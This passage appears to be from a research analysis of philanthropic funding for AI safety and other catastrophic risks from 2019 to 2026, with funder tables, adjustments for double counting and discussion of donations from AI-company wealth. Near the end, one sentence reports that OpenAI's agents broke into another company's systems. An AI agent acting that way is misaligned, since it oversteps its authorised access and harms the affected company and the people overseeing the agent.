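The wide count also somewhat understates AI's share. It includes general philanthropy for biosecurity and nuclear issues, but McAleese left out AI work on fairness, privacy, jobs and disinformation. There is no good total for that work. If it came to $100 million, AI's share would rise from 16% to 22%, so this omission probably does not explain most of the difference between the two counts.

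AI's share has clearly grown since 2019, when 80,000 Hours' narrow estimates put it at 43%. Biosecurity funding barely changed, from about $41 million in that breakdown to $42.7 million here. AI funding rose from $40 million to $88.3 million on McAleese's figures, or to $192.7 million using Coefficient Giving's own. The larger increase is partly because the higher figure includes fieldbuilding, which 80,000 Hours had mostly counted separately.

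### Including climate philanthropy

Climate change could also count as a global catastrophic risk, at least if warming is extreme. Donors give billions of dollars a year to climate work. If all of it were included, AI's share of the wide total would be 9% if climate giving were $1 billion, 3% if it were $5 billion, and less than 2% if it were $10 billion.

Most of that money pays for cutting emissions, which reduces the chance of extreme warming but also has many other benefits. A narrow count would include only work aimed specifically at catastrophic warming. Adding all of the $11 million that 80,000 Hours counted for other catastrophic risks in 2019 lowers AI's narrow share for 2024 from 79% to 75%.

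### The case for each count

The argument for a narrow count is that general work often doesn't address the worst outcomes. Biosecurity philanthropy mostly pays for vaccines, surveillance and research into how diseases develop. The researcher found little money from outside effective altruism for protective equipment that would work in an extreme pandemic, or for far-UVC, ultraviolet light that can disinfect indoor air. A donor who saw only the $1 billion total might wrongly conclude that this work was well funded.

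A wide count includes work that helps with catastrophic risks even when the funder has another purpose. For example, the methods for detecting drug-resistant bacteria are much the same as those for detecting a new pathogen. A narrow count can exclude a laboratory because its funder cares about ordinary infections, but include a similar laboratory because its funder worries about engineered pandemics.

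The disagreement is partly about how well general preparations would work in the worst cases. One reader of the biosecurity estimate argued that vaccine research and stronger health systems in poorer countries already reduce catastrophic risks. The researcher agreed that the benefits overlap, but thought these measures would help less against an engineered disease that spread unusually fast and killed a large proportion of those infected, so preventing its release would matter more.

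One compromise is to include general work at a discount. If a dollar of general biosecurity or nuclear funding counts as a tenth of a dollar aimed at the worst outcomes, AI's share is 56%. The one-tenth figure is only an illustration, and nobody has good evidence for the right discount. The discount may also differ between risks, since a new vaccine platform could help in many kinds of pandemic, while a general peace programme might do little to prevent a large nuclear war.

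## 2025 and 2026: the sharp rise in AI safety grants

Coefficient Giving doubled its AI commitments to $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on course to commit more than $1 billion by the end of the year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants also grew, from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million by September 2026.

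Coefficient Giving's plans grew during 2026. Its spring job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, gave an expected total of about $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. The September figures total at least $1.15 billion, even though they leave out the last months of biosecurity grants.

### Why Coefficient Giving sped up

Coefficient Giving cited two main reasons for the increase. Many experts now expect AI that transforms society to arrive sooner than they once did, perhaps within a few years. The funder also expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be ready for it. Hiring and planning take time, so it argued that money today is worth more to an organisation than money in two years.

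A typical grant from the funder now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The funder approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute 12 days after their first conversation. It also makes larger grants than before, and most of its catastrophic risk grants over $20 million date from 2026.

The largest AI safety grant was $160 million for Resolution, led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, including a small budget for regranting, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power. A total based on commitments may therefore include money that Resolution never receives.

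Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. It had already received $36 million in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

### What the main funders expect to give

Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 lists 13 funders. The amounts add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

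| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million | Its own plans |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's guess |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target it has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The most it plans to give |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100 million | Its own target |
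| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Its main grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Its first grant round |
| AISTOF | $15 million | $40 million | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million | Grants so far, scaled up to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | $10 million | Part of a pledge lasting several years |
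| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Grants so far, scaled up to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million | |

Several of these funders are new or recently became large. Astralis is a British nonprofit that pools money from more than a dozen donors, mainly for work in Asia and Europe. Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in July 2026, lets donors share the work of choosing grants. The GTR AI Safety Fund gives away money from the German investor Jan Beckers. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

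The 2025 total is not directly comparable with the $192.7 million estimate for 2024. It includes $115 million from Longview, Macroscopic, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences, which the 2024 estimate left out. Its figure for Coefficient Giving also comes from the public database. Using the funder's own figure of $351 million instead lowers the total to $508 million.

### How reliable the 2026 total is

The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is the least well-supported large figure in the table. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. The programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so some of the money may fall outside AI safety.

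Other large figures are less certain. Longview once said it aimed to move $200 million in 2026, but now says only that it expects the year to be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Astralis had "mobilised" more than $60 million by August, which may mean it raised the money rather than granted it. Manifund's figure for AISTOF is $40 million, but the estimate in its own Trace database is $25 million.

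Coefficient Giving's publicly known grants so far total at least $527 million, a little over half of its $1 billion target. Its two relevant funds listed $286.9 million for 2026, and three announced grants missing from those lists account for the rest.

Some totals include causes other than AI safety. Macroscopic's limit of $100 million covers all its areas, including animal welfare and democracy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $64 million covers every cause in its main round, but not the separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement that the fund added in 2026.

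The table may also count some money twice. SFF's main round recommended $63.13 million in 2026, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder. Tallinn's contribution was almost the same as the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, so SFF's growth came from Moskovitz. If Coefficient Giving's total already includes his contribution, the table counts it in both rows.

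Smaller overlaps are also likely:

- Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million to the first Lightcone round, and the LTFF about $2 million. Lightcone Commons splits the cost of a shared grant between its funders, each of which may also record its own part.
- BlueDot's $11 million may come largely from Coefficient Giving.
- AISTOF had made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund.
- Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million in collaboration with Macroscopic, and both may count it.

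Together with Moskovitz's money in SFF, these overlaps could reach $60 million. That is only 3% of the total, so the unmet targets and the guess for the OpenAI Foundation matter much more. A more cautious estimate for 2026 is about $1.4 billion:

| Adjustment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total from the bulletin | $1,852 million |
| Longview: use the 2025 figure | −$140 million |
| OpenAI Foundation: use the $130 million it has described | −$120 million |
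| Macroscopic: use the 2025 figure | −$70 million |
| Astralis: use the amount mobilised by August | −$40 million |
| AISTOF: use the Trace estimate | −$15 million |
| SFF: remove other causes, at their 2025 share | −$9 million |
| Possible double counting | −$60 million |
| Cautious total | $1,398 million |

Even the cautious estimate assumes that Coefficient Giving, which supplied 72% of the total for 2025, reaches $1 billion. Its share falls to 54% in 2026 if every funder meets its target, but stays at 72% on the cautious estimate.

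### AI's share in 2025

On the broadest count, AI received 84% of Coefficient Giving's combined AI and biosecurity funding in 2025. The $351 million behind that figure probably includes AI governance, judging partly by the job advertisement. The governance team moved more than $140 million in 2025 and the technical team granted $157 million, which would leave about $54 million for fieldbuilding and other work. If the $351 million excluded governance, those other areas would have received $194 million, more than twice the $85 million in the public list of the GCR Opportunities Fund. In that case, adding governance would raise AI's share to 88%.

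AI received about 86% of SFF's 2025 round, though the share could be between 82% and 89% because some recipients work on several causes. Catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity received only about $0.16 million.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), $9.7 million of the fund's $34.33 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave too.

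A rough total for all the narrow funders gives a similar share for AI:

| Area | Funding in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI: Coefficient Giving | $351 million |
| AI: other funders in the bulletin | $151 million |
| Biosecurity | $73 million |
| Nuclear and other risks | $26 million |
| Total | $601 million |
| AI's share | 84% |

The biosecurity figure combines grants from Coefficient Giving and SFF with at least $5 million from the grantmaker Sentinel Bio. The last category includes $15 million that Longview appears to have directed to causes other than AI, and $10.8 million that donors contributed to Founders Pledge's programme. On a wide count, AI's share was about 32%, assuming that general biosecurity and nuclear philanthropy did not change after 2024.

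*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) provides a partial check on the $601 million. Moore collected figures from more than 70 organisations that direct donations to charities they consider highly effective. These organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025, roughly 30% of it (about $600 million) for catastrophic risks. The close match is partly luck, since Moore's percentages are rough and the data omit Macroscopic and AISTOF.

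AI's share for 2026 can't be calculated yet, because Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for AI is a target for the full year, while its $150 million for biosecurity covers only the first eight months. Dividing the AI figure by the sum of the two gives 87%. If biosecurity grants continued at the same pace, they would reach about $225 million for the year and AI's share would be 82%. But another month like August could change either total considerably.

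### Has AI displaced work on other risks?

Some people who work on other catastrophic risks think AI has taken money from their work, and they discussed this in the comments on Jacco Rubens's funding data. Rubens had looked at Open Philanthropy's grants and found that funding for AI had risen, while funding for other catastrophic risks was about the same as over the previous five years or so. On those figures, the additional money for AI was either new or came from causes outside catastrophic risk.

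One commenter said this did not match what was happening to the organisations. ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global disaster, had cut back heavily. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had also shrunk. FHI had closed, although not explicitly for lack of money.

Rubens replied that the comparison covered only Open Philanthropy and used that funder's own categories. The categories outside AI were mainly biosecurity and the science supporting it. Level funding in those categories is weak evidence about funding for an organisation that works on food supplies or on several risks at once, so both sides could be right.

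The biosecurity figures support Rubens. EA funders' biosecurity giving barely changed between 2019 and 2024, so it lost value to inflation, but it did not collapse as AI funding grew. Since then, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants have grown about as fast as its AI grants, more than doubling in 2025 and again by September 2026.

Nuclear funding fell sharply, by about $56 million between 2018 and 2021, but AI is unlikely to be the main cause. All AI safety funding at the time was only tens of millions of dollars a year, and most of the nuclear money came from foundations outside effective altruism.

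More recently, at least one funder of nuclear work has grown. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* reports that contributions to its programme rose 277% in 2025, to $10.8 million. The programme focuses on competition between the United States, Russia and China, and its grants included $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war. The $10.8 million includes gifts to the separate Patient Philanthropy Fund, so the amount spent on this work in 2025 was probably lower.

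The evidence for displacement is better for the remaining risks. They received an estimated $11 million in 2019, according to 80,000 Hours, whereas SFF gave them almost nothing in 2025. It recommended $30,000 for ALLFED, less than the $40,000 it had already paid the organisation in an earlier, faster grant.

Smaller funders may also have moved towards AI. Excluding Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, the organisations in Moore's data increased their total giving from about $340 million to $490 million in 2025. The share for catastrophic risks fell from about 30% to 20%, so the amount stayed near $100 million. SFF, Longview and Astralis gave at least $70 million of that amount in 2025, mostly for AI, which leaves little for other catastrophic risks.

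Funding for other risks can also shrink when organisations change what they work on, even if the same organisations keep getting grants. Many of SFF's earlier recipients had moved mainly into AI in the year or two before the 2025 round.

### Expected donations from AI company wealth

Employees and founders of AI companies could soon give far more than the field's current funders. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that AI wealth would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of that a year, they would give away $37 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the amount could be around $40 billion, which is Ransohoff's estimate rounded up.

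That money would go to every kind of cause. AI safety would have to receive 5% of the $37 billion to match the $1.85 billion in Manifund's table for 2026.

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, went public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's charitable commitments were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. These commitments consist of shares in a company-owned fund, shares pledged by employees, and the company's matching contributions. The founders have also promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price, but these pledges are not legally binding.

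These amounts depend on the share price. The $156 billion had fallen to $144 billion by the third day of trading, at $87.64 a share. An 80% fall from that price would leave about $29 billion.

A fall of that size would also hurt existing funders. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn have much of their wealth invested in AI. Chen asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value within two years. One reported that Claude's answer was 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. Another thought the loss might matter less than it seems, since money for AI safety could be less valuable if AI progress had stalled.

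In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) raised the related concern that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. For example, Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents after they broke into another company's systems, relies on grants from Coefficient Giving.

Even if share prices don't fall, much of the money will take time to arrive. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

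Nobody knows how much of it will go to catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes poverty and animal welfare charities that are also preparing for new donations. Some donors have longstanding ties to effective altruism, but they may still give to other causes, since roughly half of the money in Moore's data went to global health. Berger said that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" how much the new donors would give through it.

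A shortage of people who can choose grants may also slow grantmaking. In the spring, Coefficient Giving said its biggest constraint was people, not funding. It has 43 grant staff on teams focused on AI, so committing $1 billion in 2026 means about $23 million per person. At that rate, another $1.85 billion a year would require about 80 more people.

SFF and Lightcone Commons get around this partly by using part-time evaluators. Twelve people recommended SFF's $63 million in 2026. Using part-time evaluators works best when good organisations are already applying for money. Coefficient Giving increasingly looks for gaps in the field and recruits people to start new organisations, which takes much more staff time per grant.
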